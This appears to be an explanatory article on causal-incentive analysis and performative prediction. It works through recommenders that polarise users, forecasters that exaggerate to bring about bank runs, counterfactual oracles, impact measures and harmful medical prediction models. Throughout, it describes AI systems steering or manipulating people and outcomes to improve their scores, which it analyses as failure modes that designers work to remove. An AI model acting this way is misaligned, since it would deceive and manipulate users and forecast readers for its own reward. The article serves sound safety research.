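A variable can also influence the decision. A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention on X would change the decision while the policy stays fixed, that is, if D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some value x and some setting ε of the exogenous variables. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A response incentive gives the agent no reason to change X. For example, Mr Jones does better if his watering depends on the weather, but he cannot change the weather.

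In a fuller example, Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. They assume that race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. The model's utility is the accuracy of its predictions.

To find the possible response incentives, first delete the arrows into the decision that come from useless observations. The result is the minimal reduction of the diagram. An observation is useless in this sense, or "nonrequisite", if it is d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and all the other observations. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, ignoring the direction of the arrows. There are two ways for a path to be blocked:

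- It passes through a known variable, other than one where two arrows meet head to head.
- It passes through a variable where two arrows meet head to head, and neither that variable nor anything downstream of it is known.

Once the prediction and the school are known, every path from gender to accuracy is blocked, so the arrow from gender to the prediction is removed. The arrow from the school to the prediction stays because the school gives information about the student's education, and therefore about the grade.

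A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. For the grade predictor, such a path runs from race to school to prediction. Every optimal predictor may therefore respond to race, even though none observes it. Counterfactual fairness requires that a change in someone's race would not have changed the decision about them. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates this requirement exactly when there is a response incentive on race. The university can remove the incentive by withholding the name of the school from the model, though this would presumably make its predictions less accurate.

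Designers want some response incentives, such as an AI system's incentive to respond to its off switch, but others deserve suspicion, such as a forecaster's incentive to respond to how easily its readers can be swayed.

The minimal reduction is also needed for value of control. A diagram admits value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to utility. In Mr Jones's case, the reduction removes the arrow from the newspaper's arrival to his watering, and with it the only path from the newspaper to the grass. The instrumental control incentive doesn't need the reduction, because its path starts at the decision and can't return there through an observation without forming a loop, which the diagram doesn't allow.

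### Redesigning the recommender

The full diagram for the recommender includes the user's original opinions and a model of those opinions, which the algorithm uses to choose posts. The posts and the original opinions affect the user's influenced opinions. The number of clicks depends on the posts and the influenced opinions. The table lists what this diagram admits.

| Variable | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | Response incentive |
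|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model of original opinions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Influenced opinions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clicks | Yes | Yes | No |

The algorithm would do better if users' initial opinions were more predictable, but it chooses posts after those opinions have formed. It can change only users' later opinions and their clicks.

The algorithm has an incentive to influence users' opinions only if posts change opinions and opinions change the reward. Carey and colleagues think designers can do little about the first link, so they remove the second by rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts, rather than for real clicks. Influenced opinions then have no path to utility, so the criterion rules out an incentive to influence them. Predicted clicks are on a path from the decision to utility, so the algorithm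 still has a reason to find posts that the original user would like.

In the numerical example, the redesigned algorithm earns its reward from the column for moderate users, where calm posts score 5 and angry posts score 4, so it shows calm posts. But if angry posts earned 6 clicks from moderate users, it would show them and polarise the user as a side effect.

The redesign works only if the predictions are about the original user. A model fitted to users who had already spent weeks reading angry posts would predict the clicks of polarised people, so using its predictions as the reward would favour posts that suit polarised people. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if it were offered on its own. Carey and colleagues suggest showing each user only one post when collecting the data.

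They also warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable makes little practical difference if an incentive on a proxy for it leads to the same decisions. Suppose designers removed every path through a user's political opinions but left one through the user's mood. If the posts that stir up the user's mood are also the ones that polarise, the algorithm would choose much the same posts as before.

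Carey's later version of the redesign rewards the clicks the user would have made after viewing posts that change nobody's preferences. This makes the goal more precise but harder to measure, because nobody can observe how a user who has seen the real posts would have behaved had they seen those posts instead. Carey cites a 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues that describes assumptions under which developers can infer these clicks from gradual shifts in a user's behaviour.

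*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the method to any "delicate" variable Z, one for which it is hard to specify a good value and easy to do deliberate harm. The objective scores each action by the utility it would bring if Z had the value it would have had under a default action. With calm posts as the default, this gives the redesigned scores of 5 and 4. The reward is the same kind of nested counterfactual that the definition of the incentive uses.

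This approach requires the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that an agent with no reason to influence it is unlikely to damage it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but they call proving stability an open challenge. Designers also need causal assumptions to calculate the reward, because experiments alone can't identify the relevant effects more than one time step ahead.

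### What the diagrams leave out

Everitt and colleagues consider the need to know the causal structure less of a problem for designers, who determine many of the arrows by deciding what the agent observes and what it is rewarded for. But designers don't decide how posts affect opinions or how a forecast affects depositors. If they wrongly leave out one of those arrows, the criterion may rule out an incentive that the system has. Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in the diagrams.

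Even when analysts agree on the facts, the answer can depend on which part of a system they treat as the agent. Carey gives an example, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, of a program trained by Q-learning. The program learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in each state, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole program and its utility is the reward, the state that follows its action lies on a path to utility and admits an instrumental control incentive. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is the estimate, which depends on the current state and the action but not on the next state. The incentive disappears from the diagram, although the program has not changed. Any harmful effect on the next state could be just as finely tuned to the reward as before, so the second diagram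 offers little reassurance.

The criteria also cover only one decision at a time, and an incentive can depend on the agent's other decisions. In Carey's example, a combination lock opens only for 9, 9. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if it entered 9 first, but not if it entered 8, because the lock will then stay shut whatever comes next. To rule out an incentive for one decision, an analyst can treat the other decisions as ordinary variables and look for a path. If there is none, no policy for the other decisions can create the incentive.

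A diagram can't measure an incentive's strength. The recommender gains 4 clicks through its effect on opinion. If a moderate user clicked 7.99 times on angry posts instead of 4, the gain would be 0.01 clicks, but the diagram would be the same. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst would have to know how strongly posts affect opinions and how strongly opinions affect clicks.

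## Can the same forecast carry an incentive under one scoring rule and none under another?

Yes, because the effect of a forecast depends on its readers, while the incentive depends on which outcomes count towards the forecaster's score. An invented example illustrates this. Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the probability of a bank run

q(p) = 0.15 + 0.8p.

The probability of a bank run is 0.15 with no forecast or a published forecast of 0, and 0.95 with a published forecast of 1. Each percentage point added to the forecast raises the probability of a run by 0.8 of a percentage point, and this 0.8 is the depositors' susceptibility. Only a forecast of 0.75 is self-fulfilling, since 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.75.

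To find the newspaper's performative power, let each depositor's data point record whether the bank fails, and suppose that a higher forecast never prevents a run that a lower one would have caused. The effect of changing the forecast is then the change in q. If today's forecast is 0, performative power is 0.80, the effect of publishing 1 instead. If it is 0.75, performative power is 0.60, because publishing 0 would lower q by 0.60, while publishing 1 would raise it by only 0.20. Neither figure depends on how the newspaper pays its forecaster.

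In all three arrangements below, the newspaper measures accuracy by squared error. The forecaster's loss is (p − y)², where y is 1 if there is a run and 0 if not. The arrangements differ only in which outcomes the newspaper uses for y.

### Scoring the outcome that follows publication

Suppose first that the newspaper publishes the forecast, waits to see what happens to the bank, and scores the forecaster on that. The expected loss is

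q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.15 + 0.5p − 0.6p².

The expected loss is 0.15 at p = 0, rises to about 0.25 near p = 0.42, and falls to 0.05 at p = 1. The forecaster therefore does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the run's actual probability 0.95. The self-fulfilling forecast of 0.75 has a much higher expected loss of 0.1875.

The expected loss also equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures the forecaster's inaccuracy, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows q. A forecast of 0.75 is perfectly accurate, but the bank's fate remains very uncertain, so the second term is 0.1875. A forecast of 1 is wrong by five percentage points, which adds only 0.0025 to the loss, and it reduces the second term to 0.0475.

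We can test for an instrumental control incentive on the run by keeping the forecast at 1 but giving the run the probability it would have had if the newspaper had published 0. This raises the expected loss from 0.05 to 0.85. Since 1 is the only optimal forecast, the incentive is present. Carey's stricter test for intention is also met, because a forecast of 1 would do far worse than a forecast of 0 if it had no effect on the bank. The forecaster therefore chooses 1 for that effect.

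Hardt and colleagues call this ex-post optimisation because it chooses a model by its score on the data that the model itself brings about, whereas ex-ante optimisation fits a model to data already collected. A platform optimises ex-post if it chooses between models by A/B testing them on live users, or if it explicitly models how users will respond.

Hardt and colleagues separate learning from steering by splitting a model's loss after release into two parts. One is the loss it would have had on data produced under an earlier model. The other is the change in that loss caused by releasing the new model. If the earlier forecast was 0, the split for a forecast of 1 is

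0.05 = 0.85 + (0.05 − 0.85).

The forecast scores very badly on the old data, but the gain from steering more than offsets this. The steering term is the same 0.80 difference as in the incentive test, because both calculations hold the forecast at 1 and work out what its loss would be if depositors had read a 0.

### Refitting to the last round's outcomes

Now suppose that each round the forecaster chooses the number that would have had the smallest squared error on the previous round's outcomes. That number is the previous round's frequency of runs, which is close to the true probability if each round contains enough cases. Before any forecast, the probability of a run is 0.15, so the newspaper publishes 0.15. Publishing this raises the probability to 0.27, so the next forecast is 0.27, followed by 0.366, 0.443 and so on. Each refit closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.75, and after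 19 refits the forecast is within 0.01 of it.

Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. They prove that it converges quickly to a performatively stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved at least as much as some upward-opening parabola) and the data do not change too much when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, the procedure may never settle. For example, if readers reacted so strongly against the forecast that q(p) = 1 − p, a forecast that started at 0.15 would alternate between 0.85 and 0.15 forever.

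Under refitting, the forecaster has no incentive to influence the run, because the outcomes that determine the loss have already happened when the forecaster chooses the forecast. The new forecast affects whether the bank fails, but that outcome enters only the loss used to choose the next forecast. A causal influence diagram of one round therefore has no path from the forecast through the run to the forecast's own loss. This assumes the forecaster minimises each round's loss separately. A forecaster who minimised the total loss over many rounds would have an incentive to influence earlier outcomes, because they enter later losses.

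The successive forecasts also do not look like an attempt to reduce the loss on the outcomes that follow publication. That loss is 0.21 for the first forecast, rises to 0.25 by the fourth, and then falls towards 0.1875. The forecasts settle at 0.75, even though a forecast of 1 would score much better. The probability of a run still grows fivefold.

Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example with a biased coin. The forecaster sees a feature X, which is either 1 or −1, and predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures the influence of the forecast. Refitting settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), while loss after publication is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the stable forecast for X = 1 is 0.625, which matches the true probability. The best-scoring forecast is about 0.667, which exaggerates the resulting true probability of about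 0.633, as in the bank example.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes the incentive by rewarding a forecaster only when its forecast stays secret. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give the reward as

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where o is the oracle's report, F is the quantity it predicts and S is a proper scoring rule. I_E is 1 if the system withholds the report and 0 otherwise.

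This restores the usual argument for honesty under a proper scoring rule. Nobody reads a withheld report, so the report cannot change the expected value of F on the days that count toward the reward. The oracle maximises its reward by reporting what it expects to happen on those days. In the bank example, it reports 0.15 and its expected loss is 0.1275. Withholding reports more or less often changes the size of the expected reward but not the best report. On days when the report is not withheld, the newspaper publishes 0.15, and the probability of a run becomes 0.27.

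By the incentive test, the forecaster clearly has no incentive to influence the run here. On days when the newspaper publishes the report, the reward is zero whatever happens to the bank. On days when it withholds the report, a different report would not have changed the outcome. The path criterion is less helpful if the diagram uses one node for the run on both kinds of day. The diagram then has a path from the forecast through the run to the score, although the first arrow applies only on published days and the second only on withheld days.

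Everitt and colleagues solve this problem with a twin network, a diagram that contains two copies of the world. In one copy, people read the answer and it affects what happens. The reward depends only on the other copy, where nobody reads the answer, so no path runs from the answer through the world to the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on, down to 0. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network learned only from withheld predictions. Its error fell to zero on those predictions but not on published ones.

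For that company, a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true, and refitting to published results would approach that figure. A forecaster scored on published results would also choose 10.5, because these profits have no random element. In the bank example, exaggerating improves the forecaster's score because the outcome is uncertain and the forecaster can reduce that uncertainty.

The counterfactual oracle's forecast is thus accurate about a world in which nobody reads it. This may be what readers want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone asking about future risks would like the predictions to be self-negating. A regulator who reads that a run has a 15% chance if nobody sees the forecast can act to reduce that chance. The paper also proposes a version of the oracle that withholds answers only in its planning model, so real users still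 get every answer. That version presumably depends on the model correctly predicting what would happen without the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke set several conditions for using their design:

- The answer must be checkable on withheld days. To ask whether a medical treatment works, the researchers must be willing to try it without having seen the oracle's answer.
- The oracle must not be able to manipulate the automatic system that does the checking.
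- After withholding an answer, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle. The first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

They also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people always read but which can choose only from a short list of answers believed to be safe. This limits its capacity to influence outcomes without removing its incentive. Suppose the newspaper's oracle can answer only "run" or "no run", which have the same effect as forecasts of 1 and 0, and is rewarded for being right. "No run" would be right 85% of the time and "run" 95% of the time, so it would answer "run". Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against such questions and prefer those whose best answer is the same whether or not anybody hears it, which they call top answer preserving.

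### More and less susceptible depositors

The depositors' susceptibility also affects the three arrangements differently. If s replaces the 0.8, then q(p) = 0.15 + sp. The table gives either the best report when the forecaster knows s or the forecast at which refitting settles, with the resulting probability of a run in brackets.

| Susceptibility s | Scored on the published outcome | Refitted each round | Scored only when withheld |
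|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 (0.15) | 0.15 (0.15) | 0.15 (0.15) |
| 0.4 | 0 (0.15) | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.15 (0.21) |
| 0.8 | 1 (0.95) | 0.75 (0.75) | 0.15 (0.27) |

If depositors ignore the forecast, all three arrangements produce the same honest forecast, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. At s = 0.4, the forecaster scored on the published outcome reports 0, although a run has a probability of 0.15, because a higher forecast would make a run more likely and the outcome harder to predict. The incentive test again finds an incentive, because the expected loss from reporting 0 would rise from 0.15 to 0.55 if a run had the probability that follows a forecast of 1. Here the incentive helps the bank, since the self-fulfilling forecast would have made a run more likely.

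As s increases, the best report under this arrangement falls from 0.15, reaching 0 at s = 0.3. It stays there until s = 0.7, where forecasts of 0 and 1 score equally well, and then jumps to 1. A small change in the depositors can therefore switch the forecaster from reassuring them to frightening them, even though its objective stays the same.

A forecast can change with its readers' susceptibility even when the forecaster has no incentive to influence the run. This happens under refitting, because susceptibility affects the past outcomes to which the forecaster fits the next forecast. Accuracy is therefore more informative about steering than whether the forecast changes with susceptibility. Once refitting has settled, its forecasts come true, while the forecaster scored on published outcomes reports 0 when the truth is 0.15 and 1 when it is 0.95.

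### How much steering can gain

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power limits how much its predictions can gain from steering. Write PR for performative risk, the expected loss of a model on the data that its own release produces. Then

PR(ex-ante) ≤ PR(ex-post) + 4LP.

P is performative power, and L is the largest change in the loss per unit of change in the data. If P is small, the best ex-post model can do only slightly better than one fitted to old data, so a firm has little reason to try steering.

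The proof uses the fact that the populations produced by any two of the firm's models differ by at most 2P. It has three steps:

1. Evaluate the ex-ante model on the old data instead of the data it produces. Its loss changes by at most 2LP.
2. Replace it with the ex-post model, still on the old data. The loss cannot fall, because the ex-ante model was the best fit to those data.
3. Evaluate the ex-post model on the data it produces. Its loss changes by at most another 2LP.

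Suppose the bank's old data come from days when the newspaper published 0. The ex-ante forecast is 0.15, with a loss of 0.2115 after publication. The ex-post forecast is 1, with a loss of 0.05, so steering reduces the loss by 0.1615. Since y is 0 or 1, a change in the outcome can alter the squared error by at most 1, so L = 1. With P = 0.80, the bound on the gain is 3.2, about twenty times the actual gain. The bound is uninformative here because it exceeds the largest possible squared error.

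The bound is loose at every step. The proof allows the loss to change by 1.6 in each of steps 1 and 3, but it changes by 0.084 in step 1 and 0.80 in step 3. In step 2, the loss increases by 0.7225, which is counted as zero in the bound. The old data here come from the same state used to measure P, so the factor of 4 could be 2, but a bound of 1.6 would be no more useful.

The bound is more informative when P is small, but it is still very loose. If s = 0.01, performative power measured from a forecast of 0 is 0.01, and the bound on the gain from steering is 0.04. The actual gain is about 0.000004, because the best report under realised-outcome scoring is almost the same as the ex-ante forecast.

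Competition can reduce a forecaster's gain from influencing the outcome, because each forecaster has only part of the influence. Suppose that many newspapers each publish a forecast and are scored against the outcome that follows publication, and that a run has probability 0.15 plus 0.8 times the average forecast. In a Nash equilibrium, no newspaper can reduce its expected loss by changing only its own forecast. The equilibrium forecast is about 0.92 with ten newspapers and about 0.76 with a hundred. Hardt and colleagues prove that in a market of this general kind, where identical firms share the population equally, the equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point as the number of firms grows. If the hundred newspapers colluded, they would all publish 1, as a single newspaper would.

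### Why proper scoring rules don't guarantee self-fulfilling forecasts

Scoring rules other than squared error can also lead the forecaster to exaggerate. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper scoring rule can reward a forecast that is not self-fulfilling, even when exactly one forecast would be. They treat a self-fulfilling forecast as the honest one because it matches what the forecaster believes after making it.

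The proof starts from a hypothetical world where every forecast comes true, so the event's actual probability after a forecast p is q(p) = p. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of p, so for any forecast p* strictly between 0 and 1, some other forecast has a higher expected score. Tilting the line q(p) very slightly around p* makes p* the only forecast that comes true, but it changes the expected scores so little that the other forecast's is still higher.

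This situation is also common. Under squared error with q(p) = 0.15 + sp, any best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − q(p) = s(p − ½).

The left side is the error in the report. The right side is zero only if the readers ignore the forecast or the report is exactly ½. If s = 0.2, for example, the best report is about 0.083, but the true probability is then 0.167. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the function relating forecasts to outcomes is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability is zero that an optimal report between these extremes is accurate.

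They also limit the size of the error. For two outcomes under the quadratic rule, the error is at most half the sensitivity of the outcome to the forecast, which is s/2 in the bank example. At s = 0.4 the limit is 0.20 and the error is 0.15. At s = 0.8 the limit is 0.40, but the error is only 0.05, because q(p) rises almost as fast as p and the forecaster can't report more than 1.

If there are only two outcomes and the designer knows how sensitive they are to the forecast, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. Such a rule replaces the quadratic curve with an exponential one. For example, if the expected score of an honest forecast follows e^(80p), the original bank's best report is 0.80 and the true probability is 0.79. But the same error then lowers the expected score about 600,000 times as much when the true probability is near two thirds as when it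 is near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a comparable guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. They doubt that anyone could pay a human expert this way, and they warn that an AI system trained with such a rule might predict badly where the stakes are low.

Even an accurate forecaster may have a reason to influence the outcome if more than one forecast would come true. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, a curved function gives three self-fulfilling forecasts: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Among self-fulfilling forecasts, a strictly proper rule gives the best score to either the highest or the lowest, and the exponential rule above favours 0.9. A forecaster could therefore report honestly and still have a strong reason to bring about a run. Refitting would instead lead to 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any above it. Oesterheld and colleagues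 suggest that refitting could be safer, because the system would not choose between these outcomes to serve a goal.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every relationship between forecast and outcome of a given sensitivity. When the forecaster's influence is small, the error a designer must tolerate grows at least in proportion to that influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five outcomes, using the quadratic rule and 1,000 randomly generated linear relationships. In the 948 runs that finished in time, the best report was on average 0.10 from the true distribution and 0.15 from the self-fulfilling forecast, measured as straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. Because the relationships were artificial, these distances don't show how large the errors would be for real forecasts.

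## Does a predictor without the incentive leave the outcome alone?

A predictor can still influence an outcome it has no incentive to influence, because the definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes side effects. Carey notes that even if every optimal policy changes a variable in the same way, there is no incentive on that variable if it does not affect utility. For example, Mr Jones wets the pavement whenever he waters the lawn, although he has no use for a wet pavement.

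In the bank run example, predictors without the incentive to influence the outcome changed it in two cases. Refitting to past outcomes raised the probability of a run from 0.15 to 0.75, and the counterfactual oracle's published forecasts raised it from 0.15 to 0.27.

### What the redesigned recommender can still do

The redesigned recommender is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the original user predicts, so it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. For example, suppose it chooses a sequence of five posts, and the user leaves at the first link they don't click. The user has a 50% chance of clicking any cat link and a 40% chance of clicking the first panda link, but reading one panda post makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later one. Five panda posts receive an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, and five cat posts receive about 0.97. An algorithm rewarded for real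 clicks would choose the pandas. The redesigned one treats the user's interest in pandas as fixed and predicts only 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it chooses the cats.

The redesign can't help if every available post changes opinions. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued that it can also fail when a harmless choice is available. In their example, an algorithm in a mobile game chooses each new player's opponent to maximise what the player then spends on weapons. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may buy one, believing that the weapon decided the match. To stop the algorithm from exploiting this, the designers reward it for the purchases the player would have made if their opinion of the weapons hadn't changed, everything else being equal.

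Suppose the algorithm can choose an opponent with a plain longsword or one with a flashy sword that costs more and works no better. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful. With their original opinion, the player would buy the cheaper sword after either match, so the algorithm has no reason to prefer the flashy opponent. (It has no reason to avoid that opponent either.)

If the weapon is a mace instead of the flashy sword, a player who loses to it also learns how to use one, so the player's skill and opinion change together. The prices in the table are invented.

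| Opponent's weapon | Skill learned | Opinion of the mace | Actual spending | Prediction if opinion drives spending | Prediction if skill drives spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | £5 | £5 | £5 |
| Mace | Mace | Raised | £20 | £20 | £20 |
| Mace | Mace | Original | Never observed | £5 | £20 |

The reward for choosing the mace depends on the last row, which describes a situation that no player has been in. Both explanations of spending fit the data perfectly. The redesign works if the algorithm's predictor has learned that opinion drives spending, but if it has learned that skill does, the algorithm still sends new players to lose against maces.

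More data might include a few players who learned to use the mace without raising their opinion of it, but such players would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then choose everyone's opponent based on how this artist behaved.

The redesign may fail whenever the protected variable shares information with something else that affects the reward. Carey and colleagues had already warned that an incentive on a proxy can lead to the same decisions as an incentive on the variable itself. In the game, whether skill acts as a proxy depends on which pattern the predictor learned, and the diagram is the same either way. Designers could also hold skill, and anything else that changes with opinion, at its original value. But each variable held fixed makes the algorithm worse at increasing sales, and choosing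 opponents at random would be simpler.

Everitt and colleagues accepted that an agent may still influence a variable it has no control incentive on, especially if the variable is statistically dependent on utility. They defended the concept as a description of the agent's instrumental goals, since influencing a variable can be a means to utility only if the diagram admits the incentive. They renamed it from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish control as a means from control as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the problem was worse than side effects, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The new name makes the definition's scope clearer, but a designer who relies on the redesign still has to find out what the predictor has learned.

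### Impact incentives

Carey defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, which does count side effects. It compares the value of X under optimal policies with its value under a baseline policy π′ chosen by the analyst. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(X_π(ε), X_π′(ε))] > c

for some setting ε of the exogenous variables. X_π(ε) is the value of X under policy π, δ is a measure of distance, and c is a threshold greater than zero. (As printed, the definition excludes variables downstream of the decision. This must be a slip, because the theorem that follows it applies only to those variables.)

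The bank forecaster who is scored only when the forecast is withheld has one optimal report, 0.15. When the newspaper publishes it, the probability of a run is 0.27, compared with 0.15 under a baseline policy of always reporting 0. So on 12 of every 100 mornings when the forecast is published, the bank fails when it would have survived under the baseline. If the distance δ is 1 when the bank's fate differs between the two policies and 0 when it does not, δ is 1 on those mornings. The forecaster therefore has an impact incentive on the run, although it has no instrumental control incentive.

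The result depends on the baseline, so somebody has to decide what counts as leaving the bank alone. If the baseline policy were to report 0.15 every day, the optimal policy would be identical to it and there would be no impact incentive.

A diagram with one decision admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and at least one utility node are downstream of the decision. If X is not downstream, no policy can change it, so the distance is always zero. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which is at zero distance from itself. To show that the condition is sufficient, Carey builds a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and every variable on the paths to X and to utility copies the decision. The only optimal decision is 1, so X is 1, but it would be 0 under a baseline of always choosing 0.

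An instrumental control incentive needs a path from the decision through X to utility. The criterion for an impact incentive covers any ordinary variable on such a path, but it also covers variables on a separate branch, such as the pavement beside Mr Jones's lawn and the influenced opinions in the redesigned recommender. It is also less sensitive to how an analyst divides up a system. In the Q-learning example, the instrumental control incentive on the next state disappeared when the analyst treated only the action-choosing part of the program as the agent. The next state and the estimated reward are still downstream of the action, so the diagram still admits an impact incentive.

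A predictor without an impact incentive can still affect the outcome. A forecaster paid a flat fee has no such incentive, because every forecast earns the same amount, but the forecast can still frighten depositors into a bank run. Only the absence of a causal path from the forecast to the run rules this out.

Carey introduced the concept to describe harm that an agent causes unintentionally. It also clarifies the effect of an impact measure, which is a penalty added to an agent's objective for moving some variable away from a baseline. The penalty limits the impact incentive, but it also makes the objective depend on the variable, so the agent gains an instrumental control incentive to keep the variable near its baseline. For example, a recommender with a penalty on changes in political opinion would have a reason to suppress posts by people trying to change it.

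Carey considers this appropriate if the designers want to prevent any drift in opinion, whatever its source. If they object only to manipulation by the recommender, he prefers a path-specific objective, under which users can still discover new interests. Both methods require knowing what users would have thought under the baseline. An impact measure can avoid this by comparing the overall distributions of opinion under the two policies, which an experiment can measure.

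### A medical prediction that harms patients

Doctors change patients' treatment because of a hospital's prediction model, even though nobody rewards the model for changing what happens to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients who are likely to live longest. Its researchers use old records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate.

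Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The following invented numbers assume 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones.

| Tumour | Survivors with radiotherapy | Survivors without it | Model's prediction of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 60 | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 | 40% |

The model's predictions match the old records exactly. If the centre treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, it withdraws radiotherapy from everyone with a fast-growing tumour, and 20 more of them die within six months. It keeps treating patients with slow-growing tumours, who get the side effects and no benefit.

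The centre then checks how well the model is doing. Medical researchers usually check a model's discrimination, meaning how well it separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The standard measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. With only two kinds of patient, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of patients who died who had fast-growing ones. Before the change, both shares were 60/100, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards they are 60/80 and 80/120, and the AUC is about 0.71. The mean squared error also improves, from 0.24 to 0.22, because the fate of the untreated patients is easier to predict.

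The model had no instrumental control incentive on survival. Its developers fitted it to records that were complete before any doctor saw a prediction, so no path ran from the prediction through a later patient's survival to the model's accuracy on those records. But the prediction affected both that accuracy and the later patients, and this forked structure admits an impact incentive. The most accurate predictions led to 20 more deaths than a baseline of predicting 60% for everybody, because 40% is below the centre's threshold.

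Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment. The cancer model meets their definition but is not a fixed point, because it predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 20% do. If the researchers refitted it to the new records, it would predict 20%, the centre would still withhold treatment, and 20% would survive. The model would then be a fixed point, but the new records would not show that radiotherapy had kept twice as many of these patients alive.

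### When a better score means harm

The mathematical results apply to a simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays the same. Doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and now they use a prediction threshold to choose which one of the two groups to treat. Suppose they treat only patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment never makes anyone's chances worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC then cannot fall, as long as neither outcome is certain in either group. The new policy is harmful if it withdraws a treatment from a group it was helping, or introduces one to a group it hurts. These results hold regardless of how well the model performed on the old records, so a good validation study does not rule out harm.

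Because only one group's treatment changes, the AUC rises when the gap in outcomes between the groups grows. This could mean patients with a good prognosis are doing better or those with a poor prognosis are doing worse. To tell which, an investigator needs to know whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
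| Everyone | Only patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients with a poor prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only patients with a poor prognosis | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre is in the top row. The bottom row could describe a model that identifies people at high risk of a heart attack so that doctors can give them a new drug. If the drug works, fewer of them have heart attacks, their outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then stop using it, even though it had helped prevent heart attacks.

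Calibration is a different check, of whether the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. In the same setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed any group's outcomes. Either doctors treated the patients as before, or the changes in treatment made no difference. A model that was calibrated before deployment and then changes outcomes therefore loses its calibration, whether the change helps or harms patients.

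This is evidence that accurate models can cause harm, but it doesn't establish how often they do. The cancer example is hypothetical, and the only data in the paper come from simulations. In those simulations, some models were harmful even though their AUC stayed stable or rose, and this didn't require extreme treatment effects. The AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Doctors do withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis, however. For example, they use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients they expect to do badly.

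*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%, and the model predicts a lower chance for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may then get worse because they no longer receive ECMO. If ECMO improved enough to save them, the hospital wouldn't find out, because none of them would be receiving it.

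### Why accuracy conceals the effect

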